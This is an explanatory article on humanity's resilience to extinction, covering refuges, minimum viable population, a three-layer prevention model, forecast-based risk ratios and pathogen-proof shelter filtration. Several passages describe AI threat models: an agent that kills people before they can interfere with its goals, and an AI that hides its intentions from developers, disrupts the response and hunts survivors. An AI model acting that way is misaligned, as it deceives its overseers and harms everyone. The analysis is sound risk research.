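# Measures to Keep Humanity Alive Through the Worst Catastrophes, and Whether They Would Help Against AI

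## What the extinction tail is and how few survivors would be enough

Resilience to extinction is humanity's capacity to survive, and eventually recover from, a disaster that kills most people on Earth. Governments and researchers have built or proposed several ways to increase it. Refuges are places, such as bunkers or remote islands, where people are especially likely to survive and help with recovery. Other measures protect the workers who keep food, water and power flowing during an extreme pandemic, produce food when sunlight is blocked, preserve seeds and technical knowledge, or preserve a lawful government. Ordinary disaster planning covers smaller events, such as a flood, an epidemic or a cyberattack, that leave the rest of the country able to send help.

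The survival record of the genus *Homo* suggests that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year, according to estimates reviewed in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). There is no comparable record for estimating the risk from engineered viruses, nuclear arsenals or advanced AI. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) at about one in six over the coming century. Most of that came from AI that does not share human aims, which he put at one in ten. ÓhÉigeartaigh regards such figures as partly guesswork, and at least one critic thinks Ord's numbers for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

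### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe damage worldwide, but researchers disagree about how much damage qualifies. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

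Collapse means the loss of industry, trade and central government over most of the world, with survivors. It can kill more people than the event that set it off. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) explains why using economics. A modern economy needs continuous supplies of electricity, water, food, transport and medicine, and a long failure of any one of them can make the others fail. People also cooperate largely because they expect to deal with one another again. When survival is in doubt, a judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one, others then expect theft to go unpunished, and they stop investing in anything a thief could steal.

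Extinction means that nobody survives, or that the survivors eventually die out. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe a world that never recovers from collapse and is wiped out, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years later, by a hazard that an industrial society would have dealt with. They call the likelihood of such a permanent setback an open question. A collapse would be terrible but temporary if recovery were nearly certain, but if recovery is doubtful, preventing a collapse is also a way to prevent extinction.

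An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It would include a future in which billions of people are alive and well fed but live under AI systems that nobody can bring back under control. A bunker would not help in that case, because there would be no disaster to wait out. Bostrom's widely used definition refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that critics find Bostrom's own picture of a desirable future heavily transhumanist and unlikely to appeal to most people alive today.

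The extinction tail is the least likely and most severe end of the range of possible catastrophes. Even there, many people could survive. With 8 billion people alive, a disaster that kills 99% leaves 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. At 99.99% there are 800,000 survivors, and at 99.9999% there are still 8,000. Where the survivors are matters as much as how many there are. If deaths fell evenly, 99.99% mortality would leave 1,000 people in a city of 10 million and two in a town of 20,000. The 800,000 survivors could form 8,000 groups of a hundred, or be so scattered that most never meet.

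### Why a few lives could matter most

If a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people instead of 99%, it would kill 72 million more, raising the toll by less than 1%. Hanson points out that someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths would hardly distinguish the two cases. Extinction is different because it also prevents every later generation. A refuge for a hundred people would save almost nobody in any disaster that humanity is likely to see, but if a disaster killed everybody else, the refuge would determine whether humanity survived. Beckstead (2015) therefore concludes, in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, that refuges are not a cost-effective way to save lives but could conceivably be a cost-effective way to allow future generations to exist, though such costs are hard to estimate.

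How much that second figure matters depends on ethics. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, so people can oppose it without placing any value on future lives. The dispute is over how much worse it would be to lose 100% of humanity than 99.99%. The difference is 800,000 lives to someone who gives weight only to people alive today, which is a terrible loss but a ten-thousandth of the total, while to a longtermist, who places a high moral value on the lives of people not yet born, it is the whole human future. Even on the longtermist view, Hanson discounts the loss because humanity might have been about to end anyway, and because another mammal might evolve a society worth respecting within a few million years.

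ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that critics of longtermism say a focus on hypothetical future lives draws attention away from catastrophes already under way, especially those that harm marginalised and indigenous peoples. Some also worry that such high stakes could be used to justify pre-emptive military action or authoritarian rule. These objections apply most strongly to refuges for a chosen few, and much less to measures such as emergency food production, which would keep large numbers of living people from starving.

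One argument for attending to very large disasters doesn't depend on any view about future generations. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event worse than size *s* falls off roughly as *s* to the power −α. Doubling the size divides the frequency by 2^α but doubles the deaths, so each doubling multiplies the expected deaths by 2^(1−α). Hanson cites an α of 0.41 for deaths in war. At that value, each doubling in the size of a war brings about 1.5 times as many expected deaths as the one before, and most of the expected deaths from war come from wars that kill a large fraction of humanity.

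The weak point is the extrapolation. The data contain no war of that size, and Hanson offers the power law as a reference case. He also included earthquakes, but Beckstead disagrees there because rock breaks before it can store the energy for anything much above magnitude 9.6, so the curve must stop well short of a global catastrophe. Counting deaths alone, Hanson found that concern should peak at events that kill about half of humanity and drop quickly beyond that. This supports protecting food supplies and essential workers, but gives hardly any reason to build a shelter for the last hundred people. The case for such a shelter depends on counting future generations too.

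### How few would be enough

Biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of lasting the minimum viable population. Estimates for humans run from about a hundred to many thousands, partly because "lasting" has no fixed meaning. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* requires a 99% chance of persisting for 100 years with more than 90% of genetic diversity intact. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* cites a simulation of a Mars settlement in which 22 people were enough, but the colony only had to stay at ten or more people, or quickly return to ten, for 28 years. That is about one human generation, so the result has little bearing on whether a lineage would endure.

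Genetic estimates of how many survivors would be enough are based on how a small group loses inherited variation. It loses some by chance in every generation, and before long relatives are having children together. The expected loss per generation is 1/(2*N*ₑ), where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the number of people in an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variation at the same rate. With an *N*ₑ of 50, the loss is 1% a generation, or nearly 10% over ten generations (about 250 years for humans). With an *N*ₑ of 500, it is about 1% over ten generations.

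These two numbers are the "50/500 rule" that the geneticist Franklin proposed in 1980, with 50 needed to avoid the harms of inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep the capacity to adapt in the long term. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook later argued for 100 and 1,000, while others maintain that the old rule is sufficient. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters in England and Wales, describes the dispute.

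A population's effective size is usually several times smaller than its head count. The standard formula is four times the number of men times the number of women, divided by their sum, so a hundred survivors made up of 90 men and 10 women have an effective size of 36. Because some people are too old or too young to have children and family sizes are unequal, reaching a long-term target of 500 or 1,000 takes thousands of people. Hanson mentions a still higher estimate of about ten thousand for a functioning sexual species. But a population below these sizes does not die out immediately. How much genetic diversity it loses in each generation depends on its size at the time, so a group that grows fast soon stops losing much.

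Other estimates consider births, accidents and work. Marin and Beluffi simulated small groups over many generations and found that they could reasonably survive if they began with more than 98 people. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) lists the tasks that survival on Mars requires, from making air and smelting metal to raising children, and estimates the time each would take one person alone. It then divides each time by a sharing factor that grows with the number of settlers, since many people can use one air system or workshop. Salotti assumed that people can work 31.25% of all hours, and found that a settlement needs 110 people to bring the work required of each person below that limit.

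So three approaches give numbers near a hundred, counting Hanson's assumption that humanity would need a hundred survivors close together. This agreement is weak reassurance, because Salotti calls his own number a rough estimate with numerous assumptions, and it applies to people who must manufacture their air. Survivors on Earth would not have to make their air, but they might have been through a famine or a plague, and few would have trained for the job.

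Hanson based his figure of a hundred people on history. Groups of about seventy seem to have colonised both Polynesia and the Americas, and he thought humanity could regain its present numbers and productivity from such a start within twenty thousand years of relearning to farm and to share innovations. Geneticists infer founding numbers like these from the diversity of living descendants, so they are closer to counts of successful breeders than to counts of everyone who arrived. They also come from a biased sample. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *homo sapiens as endangered species*, observed that the first Americans may only have been the first group to succeed, since earlier failures would have left no trace. The founders who did succeed also had intact ecosystems and the skills to live off them. There is good evidence that a hundred people can be enough, but how often they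 would be is unknown.

Evidence from past disasters is thin as well. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that more recent evidence makes it unlikely that the supervolcanic eruption of Toba, about 74,000 years ago, nearly wiped humans out, as researchers once thought. Beckstead had already used Toba more hopefully, as the nearest precedent for a worldwide food crisis. Many eruptions of that kind have occurred over the last tens of millions of years, and none wiped out humans or their ancestors. People today have far better technology and coordination, though a much smaller share of them can hunt or farm. If Toba did not nearly wipe humans out, it is some reassurance about volcanoes but no evidence of how a population of a few thousand would recover.

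The Americas after European contact are a grimmer and better-documented case. By one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population, yet indigenous peoples survived. If the same proportion died worldwide, 800 million people would remain, far more than the numbers at issue in the extinction tail.

### What ordinary resilience planning covers

Most resilience planning stops well short of these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments launched after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its examples concern AI-enabled attacks, fake media and system failures, and draw on precedents from before AI. The last column below adds what each set of examples depends on.

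| Function | Aim | Examples | What has to be working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Make a shock less likely or less severe before it comes | Screening orders for synthetic DNA; multi-factor authentication; outside audits | Companies, regulators and auditors, ahead of the disaster |
| Absorb | Keep critical functions going during the shock | Contact tracing and quarantine; isolating infected computers while backup systems run | Health services, spare infrastructure, staff who turn up |
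| Recover | Restore normal function | Stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics; rebuilding computer systems from offline backups | Transport, clinics, electricity, replacement machines |
| Adapt | Reduce vulnerability to the next shock | Insurance; legal liability; international biosecurity rules | Courts, insurers, governments |

Nearly every entry needs a functioning society. Quarantine orders need someone to enforce them, and liability needs a court. The "resist" measures are valuable, since screening a DNA order may prevent a pandemic, but they can help only before a collapse begins. Stockpiles and offline backups come closest to being useful afterwards because they are already stored. But a warehouse of antibiotics helps only people who can reach it and know the dose, and a backup tape needs a computer and power.

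This kind of dependence causes trouble in mild disasters too. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. The storm had damaged only one region of an otherwise intact country.

Bengio and colleagues also say that there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures would work against AI-related harms. The societal resilience chapter of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of international research priorities, likewise covers monitoring the AI ecosystem and responding to incidents, which make sense while institutions still exist to do them. Refuges, emergency foods, seed vaults and plans for governing after an attack have the harder task of working when society no longer functions.

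## The three-layer model of prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide humanity's protection against extinction into three layers. Prevention, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, reduces the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response reduces the chance that a catastrophe becomes global. It can include preparations made beforehand, so it is broader than the United Nations' use of the term, which covers emergency services and public assistance. Resilience, such as stocking a bunker, reduces the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

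Over a fixed period, such as the years to 2100, a danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers. The probability of that is

p = c × g × e

where

- c is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe;
- g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global;
- e is the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

Both g and e are conditional probabilities, so an e of 0.01 means that about one in a hundred global catastrophes of this kind would end humanity. With c = 0.1, g = 0.2 and e = 0.01, p is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. The most worrying dangers are those for which none of the three numbers is tiny. A new strain of influenza could easily start and spread worldwide, but it would be very unlikely to kill everyone. A gamma-ray burst that struck the whole planet might kill everyone, but it is very unlikely to happen.

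### How a disaster could reach everyone

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort dangers by how they start, how they grow and how they finish. The last, which they divide into five classes, matters most for refuges and food stores.

A *ubiquity risk* is present everywhere people live or could plausibly live, like a gamma-ray burst or a deadly toxin spread through the atmosphere. A *vector risk* travels with people. A virus, for example, would need a long incubation period to spread everywhere before anyone reacted, and it would still have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a shelter. An *agency risk* comes from a deliberate actor, human or machine, trying to reach everyone. A direct killer that was neither everywhere nor carried by people would almost have to be deliberate, because it would be extremely unlikely to reach every group by chance.

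The other two classes leave survivors who later die out. A *habitat risk* damages the environment, for example by filling the sky with dust for so many years that farming fails. A *capability risk* removes something a society needs for its long-term survival, and the main example is a collapse from which nobody ever recovers. A disaster that killed 99.9999% of people would technically belong to these two classes, because a few thousand people would survive. But it would have to reach nearly everyone, so defences against the direct killers matter there too.

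The paper applies the full scheme to five examples:

| Example | How it starts | How it grows | How it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious: a few people intend the harm | Cascading: many moderate steps | Vector |
| An asteroid strike blocks sunlight | Natural | Large: global from the outset | Habitat |
| A false alarm sets off a nuclear war, then a nuclear winter | Accident: a few people foresee the harm but do not intend it | Leverage: a few very large steps | Habitat |
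| A conventional proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict: many people take part in deliberate harm | Leverage | Capability |
| An AI agent learns unexpectedly fast and kills people before they can interfere with its objectives | Unseen: the few people involved do not foresee the harm | Leverage | Agency |

Both nuclear examples involve the same weapons but need different remedies. More reliable warning systems would help prevent the false alarm, and emergency food would help people survive the winter that followed. Diplomacy would help prevent the proxy war, and rebuilding afterwards would require enough surviving knowledge and equipment.

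Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the AI agent an unseen risk because in 2020 they knew of no machine learning algorithm that could behave that way. That label is now out of date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. By the paper's definitions, a harm that developers foresee but do not intend is an accident risk. The remedy for unseen risks is mostly to search for dangers nobody has noticed, while the remedies for accidents include fail-safe design and, in some cases, giving up the technology. The agency label still fits, and it matters for survivors because an actor that wants nobody to survive, unlike an asteroid, can anticipate their plans.

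### Why proportional cuts matter, and when to fund all three layers

Because the three factors multiply, halving any one of them halves p. In the example with p = 0.0002, cutting c from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers p to 0.0001, and so does cutting e from 0.01 to 0.005, even though the cut in c is ten times as large in percentage points. The same holds for other proportional cuts, because log p = log c + log g + log e, so cutting any factor by a given proportion subtracts the same amount from log p.

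The same absolute cut to a factor lowers p by a larger proportion when the factor is small. Lowering e by 0.05 halves p if e was 0.1, but lowers p by less than 6% if e was 0.9. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor the money could halve the most times, and they expect factors close to 1 to be hard to halve even once. For example, a catastrophe caused by a large asteroid is almost certain to be global, so they would spend nothing on response and put the money into finding and deflecting asteroids and into securing food production.

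When every layer has a decent chance of stopping a danger, diminishing returns make it better to spread the money across the layers. Suppose the first halving costs $1 billion for e, $4 billion for c and $8 billion for g, and each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the last.

- A budget of $3 billion should all go to resilience, where it buys two halvings and cuts p to a quarter.
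- With $11 billion, the best plan is three halvings of e and one of c, which cuts p to a sixteenth. Response still gets nothing.
- With $35 billion, all three layers get money. Four halvings of e, two of c and one of g cut p to 1/128, whereas spending everything on resilience would buy five halvings and cut p only to 1/32.

So "defence in depth" is good advice for a government or for the world as a whole, but often bad advice for a small charity, which should look for the cheapest remaining way to halve the risk. The argument also assumes that each layer improves smoothly with money. But a refuge protects nobody until it has been sealed and stocked, so spending a little on each layer could achieve nothing.

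The halving rule compares layers for a single danger. It doesn't settle how to divide money between dangers, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open. Halving a one-in-100 risk of extinction reduces the probability of extinction by fifty times as much as halving a one-in-5,000 risk, though it may also cost far more.

### Estimating e from paired forecasts

Nobody has observed a human extinction, so there are no past cases from which to estimate e. A rough substitute is to divide the forecast probability of extinction from a hazard by the forecast probability of catastrophe from the same hazard. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both kinds of forecast in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts. The tournament defined catastrophe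 as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

The institute published the nuclear forecasts, Hadshar wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, and Williams wrote up the pathogen forecasts in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* All figures are medians for the period to 2100, and the last column is the quotient.

| Hazard | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied e |
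|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
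| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but their forecasts implied that, if one happened, it was about a tenth as likely to lead to extinction. This difference fits the classes of resilience failure. Forecasters in the tournament pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that few people would aim a warhead at the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. How many people would survive the aftermath depends on the severity of nuclear winter, about which the forecasters disagreed sharply. They also disagreed about whether a hostile AI would hunt down people in remote places or make the planet uninhabitable for its own purposes.

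Taken at face value, these numbers imply that a stronger resilience layer would help most against AI. On the superforecasters' figures, halving e would remove 0.19 percentage points of extinction risk from AI and 0.04 points from nuclear war. This comparison ignores how hard each halving would be. It may be very hard for AI, which could search for refuges.

The ratios are fragile. A ratio of two medians may not match any individual forecaster's view, and the individual answers were scattered. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament data, found some forecasts of exactly zero extinction risk, most of them from superforecasters. Its combined estimates of the yearly risk of extinction by nuclear war range from about one in 107,000 to one in 4,800. Only thirteen nuclear experts answered, and only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey on pathogens.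 That survey did not ask for written reasons, because the organisers feared that discussion might spread dangerous ideas. The 33% figure for engineered pathogens therefore deserves very little weight.

The AI ratio, e, also depends heavily on who is asked. The organisers could not check forecasts for 2100, so they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other forecasters would say. Among the best fifth by that measure, the ratio falls to 5% for superforecasters and 8% for experts. Other forecasts that Hadshar lists imply higher ratios, though their definitions differ. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 3.99% for an AI catastrophe and 1.9% for extinction, a ratio of nearly a half. A 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom gave 5% both for a superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for extinction, a ratio of 1. Among all superforecasters, the ratio rises from 1% for forecasts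 to 2030 to 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100, presumably because they expected later systems to be more capable.

The definitions also cause problems. The tournament counted a population of 4,000 as extinct, though a group that size might recover. It did not count a collapse before 2100 that led to extinction in 2400, which the model includes in e. Dividing the forecasts therefore misses most capability risks and may understate e, especially for nuclear war. The values of g and e depend on the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. If the threshold were the death of half of humanity, g would be smaller and e larger, but p would be the same.

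Newer forecasts don't solve this problem. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast a chance below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050 that AI will kill about a billion people. They forecast an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, compared with the 3.85% that superforecasters gave in 2022. We can't estimate e from these numbers without a matching forecast of extinction. A widely quoted kind of survey question has a different problem, because it combines extinction with outcomes in which billions of people survive but are powerless. For example, Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey with a median of 10% for "extinction or extreme disempowerment".

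Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument, with incentives to persuade, did not materially move either side of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated model or method supports such probabilities for AI. That is a good reason not to use the 18% figure in a budget calculation. The ranking of AI above nuclear war, and nuclear war above natural pandemics, is somewhat better supported, since both groups implied it and there are physical reasons to expect it.

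### When one danger defeats several layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between the layers. In their example, travel restrictions during a pandemic slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment that would have made the disease survivable. The same restrictions might incidentally hinder terrorists. A simpler failure is storing the contingency plan for a power cut only on a computer.

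The equation still holds when the layers interact, because each factor is conditional on the danger having got past the earlier layers. But a measure that halves one factor may also change the others. Suppose there is a 9% chance that amateurs start an engineered epidemic that never spreads far, and a 1% chance that experts start one with a 50% chance of going global. Then c is 0.1 and g is 0.05. Screening that stops every amateur but no experts cuts c by 90%, to 0.01. But g rises to 0.5, because only the experts' epidemics are left, so the chance of a global catastrophe is still 0.005.

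This problem is worst with a capable adversary. Suppose a planner tests each layer separately and finds that each fails against a tenth of all threats. If the failures are unrelated, one threat in a thousand gets through all three layers, but if the same tenth of threats beats every layer, one in ten does. In the second case, the planner's error would be to use the average failure rate for g and e, when any threat that could beat prevention would also beat the other two layers. An AI system that could hide its intentions from its developers might also be able to disrupt communications during the response and search for survivors afterwards. It could also shift its effort to whichever layer was weakest. The product of three separately estimated probabilities could be far too low for such an opponent, and nobody has data to estimate the correlation.

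### Risk factors and double catastrophes

Some developments weaken the layers without threatening extinction themselves, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these risk factors. A regional war can stop governments from cooperating against an unrelated danger. Growing specialisation and dependence on global trade can gradually wear down the resilience layer, without any conspicuous event that would alert people. One risk factor may raise c, g and e in the equation for many dangers at once, so reducing it could be worth more than halving c, g or e for a single danger, though the paper treats this as an open question.

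A global catastrophe raises the risk of extinction, because a second one soon afterwards might kill everyone when neither would have done so alone. The paper gives a smaller-scale precedent, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife, which is the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to Tenerife. The congestion forced pilots to taxi along the runway that others were using for take-off, which removed a precaution that normally kept the planes apart.

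The tournament's figures allow a crude estimate of the chance of a double catastrophe. Superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, or about 0.12% a year. If recovery from a nuclear catastrophe took twenty years, the chance of another global catastrophe in that time would be about 2.4%. Multiplying this by their 4% for a nuclear catastrophe gives about one in a thousand for both. That is slightly more than the 0.074% they gave for extinction by nuclear weapons, though only some double catastrophes would kill everyone. The calculation assumes that the first disaster does not make the second more likely, but it probably would, since a country that has lost its hospitals and laboratories would struggle to contain an epidemic.

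## Bunkers, islands and submarines as refuges

A refuge is meant to reduce e, the chance that a global catastrophe goes on to kill everyone. Hanson argues for building one because a disaster might leave slightly fewer people than humanity needs to recover, and then a small, well-supplied group could change the outcome. He warns against filling a refuge with things rich societies value today, because machines would break down and books would teach little of practical use. A hundred people cannot run an industrial economy and perhaps cannot even sustain a farming one. Hanson would choose real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and give them tools they find useful.

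Jason Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, thought that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. Governments already had bunkers for their leaders and plans for remote seed vaults, but he knew of no remote, self-sufficient refuge with permanent residents whose purpose was to preserve humanity. Karim Jebari (2015), in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, borrowed the idea of a safety barrier from engineering. A ship with watertight compartments, for example, can survive a hole in its hull regardless of the cause. He proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are always occupied, which might likewise protect people even from a disaster nobody had foreseen.

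### Keeping the air clean

Food and water can be stored in sealed containers, but a person breathes about a cubic metre of air an hour, and almost every building takes its air from outdoors. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) calculated how much protection people would need from a pathogen that grows outdoors and stays in the air, as bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might. They assumed an average of 10,000 infectious particles per cubic metre over a year, any one of which could start an infection. An unprotected person would inhale about 88 million particles in that time, so shelters and masks together would have to cut exposure by a factor of roughly 100 million to bring the average number inhaled below one.

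In a room with a steady supply of filtered air, the fraction of the outdoor concentration that remains indoors is

indoor / outdoor = (F × (1 − E) + L) / (F + L + D)

where

- F is the air that the fan supplies, in room volumes per hour;
- E is the fraction of particles that the supply filters remove;
- L is the air that leaks in unfiltered, in room volumes per hour;
- D is the rate at which a separate filter inside the room cleans the air again.

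Patel and colleagues' example uses two high-efficiency (HEPA) filters in a row. If each passes one particle in 10,000, the pair passes one in 100 million. With F and D both equal to 1 and no leaks, the indoor air is 200 million times cleaner than the air outside. If L is instead 0.001, meaning that one litre seeps in through cracks for every thousand litres from the fan, the indoor air is only about 2,000 times cleaner. The leak makes the room 100,000 times dirtier, and no improvement to the filters can compensate for it.

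The remedy is to keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so that air flows outward through every crack. Patel and colleagues compare such a shelter to a maximum-security biological laboratory turned inside out. Nobody has published a test showing that overpressure works at this level. Ulrik Horn, who is starting a company to make these shelters, reports in *Last Line of Defense* (2024) that a professor of cleanroom engineering thought no particle could enter against the flow. Horn reached the same conclusion from diffusion calculations for a hole half a millimetre wide. Wind is a more serious problem, because gusts can exert more than 100 pascals on a wall, enough to overcome the fan. Horn would therefore put his shelter, an inflated plastic tent, inside a garage or warehouse. Patel and colleagues also want tests of what happens at doors and when warm air rises inside a tall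 building.

Their target is an average of less than one infectious particle per worker per year, which they expect to keep more than half the workforce healthy. A refuge for the last hundred people needs a much stricter standard, because one infection could kill everybody. In the RAND design, people work eight hours a day in the outer shell, wearing respirators that cut exposure by another factor of 200. They eat and sleep unmasked in cleaner inner tents. At those rates, a hundred residents would together inhale about 0.07 particles a year, nearly all of it during working hours. The chance of at least one infection would be about 7% in the first year and 30% over five years, even if every filter worked perfectly and nobody went outside.

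Horn set a stricter requirement, at most a 1% chance that a single microbe gets through to the shelter's four occupants in a year. He assumed an outdoor concentration of 10 million microbes per cubic metre, the highest he found in dust storms. His shelter would take in about 100,000 cubic metres of air a year, containing a trillion microbes, so it could let through no more than one in 10<sup>14</sup>. This is a million times stricter than the RAND factor. The dustier air accounts for a factor of a thousand, the larger volume of air for about ten, and the 1% limit for a hundred.

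If each filter let through one particle in 2,000, as Horn's HEPA filters do, five in a row would meet his requirement. He relies on Cold War tests at Los Alamos, where filters in series removed all but one plutonium particle in 10<sup>12</sup> on average and one in 10<sup>10</sup> at worst. Patel and colleagues, including Horn, cite a 1976 Los Alamos study as a sign that each added filter helps less than the last, and ask for new experiments.

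Protecting residents outdoors is harder than protecting them inside. By the RAND formula, residents who spent four hours a day outside would need suits that cut exposure by a factor of about 15 million. (The RAND report gives 43.8 million, which is the answer for twelve hours a day.) The best suits Horn found are rated just above 50,000. At RAND's assumed concentration, someone wearing one would inhale a particle about every five hours. Horn suggests connecting the shelter to a vehicle through tunnels full of hydrogen peroxide vapour, a method he adapts from laboratories that move germ-free mice. Patel and colleagues favour a gas-tight suit with its own closed air supply, but they have no figures on how well one works in practice.

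All of these numbers are for a pathogen that fills the outdoor air. For a virus that spreads only between people, a remote site with a locked door would provide most of the protection needed. One commenter on Horn's article thought that designing for fourteen factors of ten when three would be enough must be much more expensive. Horn replied that it would not, since removing a filter would save less than 5% of the cost and the lower power demand would save perhaps 5% to 10%.

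### Food, water, power and years indoors

A shelter can also do without outside air by removing carbon dioxide chemically and adding oxygen, as submarines do. The closest test of a self-contained community is Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of glasshouses in Arizona where eight people spent two years from 1991. *EA Architect updates on civilizational shelters and career* (2022), an architect's notes on precedents for refuges, mentions a colleague's surprise that oxygen was a worse bottleneck than food. Most of the useful farm animals died, while cockroaches thrived. The crew quarrelled seriously but kept working together, perhaps because neglecting the plants would have endangered their own air. The experiment shows that eight volunteers can last two years with help just outside, but not how people would behave if everyone they knew outside was dead.

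Clean water is easiest to get from a deep, old aquifer, which surface water can take more than a century to reach. Horn expects heat to kill all but one microbe in 10 billion. Water near rotting carcasses can hold 100 million microbes per millilitre, so a litre would still contain about ten living ones after treatment. For food he would use the long-term storage methods of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Vitamins decay and fats go rancid, so he would add refrigeration and a small indoor garden. His power system has solar panels and batteries, with a propane generator for long cloudy spells. That might be enough for a year or so, but solar panels would produce little in a nuclear winter.

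The crew needs enough women and men to found a lasting population. According to Beckstead, the private shelter company Vivos planned to avoid this requirement with a "Cryovault" of frozen sperm and eggs. But storing the eggs requires liquid nitrogen, and using them requires a laboratory and women willing to carry the pregnancies.

Social stability is the least studied requirement. Patel and colleagues considered only the engineering, and they list as subjects for research the psychological effects of confinement and the question of who would command a shelter of hundreds or thousands. Nuclear submarine crews live in confined spaces under military discipline, but only for months. People who agreed to a six-month tour might have to stay for ten years.

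### What people have built, and what it costs

In 2021 and 2022, interest in purpose-built refuges rose among effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, Zhang and Karpur (2022) appealed for a leader, technical help and funders. A small incubation group prepared a catalogue of precedents and planned a weekend meeting in Oxford for August 2022. Horn's project began as *Fønix*, a plan for shelters against biological weapons, and the movement's Swedish branch incubated it.

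By December 2024 Horn now wanted to build the cheapest possible space with extreme air filtration, and his design was an inflated tent with a large room, a small room and an air lock. He estimated that the materials would cost $46,400 for six people, or about $7,700 each, including power, food and equipment for going outside. The estimate leaves out labour, design, company overheads and any building around the tent, and power would cost more in places with dark winters. Horn was about to start building his first units when he published it, so the cost and performance were both still predictions.

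Beckstead reported that Radius Engineering, a commercial shelter company, had built 1,100 shelters by 2010, which it claimed could support occupants for six months to five years, and that another company, Vivos, had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places. Around 2014, Radius shelters cost between $17,000 and $80,000 per person protected, and Vivos charged $50,000 per place.

Pressurised, filtered rooms already exist. The US National Academies describe a building in which engineers sealed the fifth and sixth floors, supplied them with filtered air and put the entrance behind a decontamination air lock. Armies have collective-protection tents that work similarly, but many of the test results are not public. In 2025 Patel and colleagues knew of no structure that had passed a test at the level their scenario demands. They recommend a month of desk research with access to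 classified data, then a six-month programme costing tens of millions of dollars, and then prototypes. The first finished shelters would go to people in the national chain of command.

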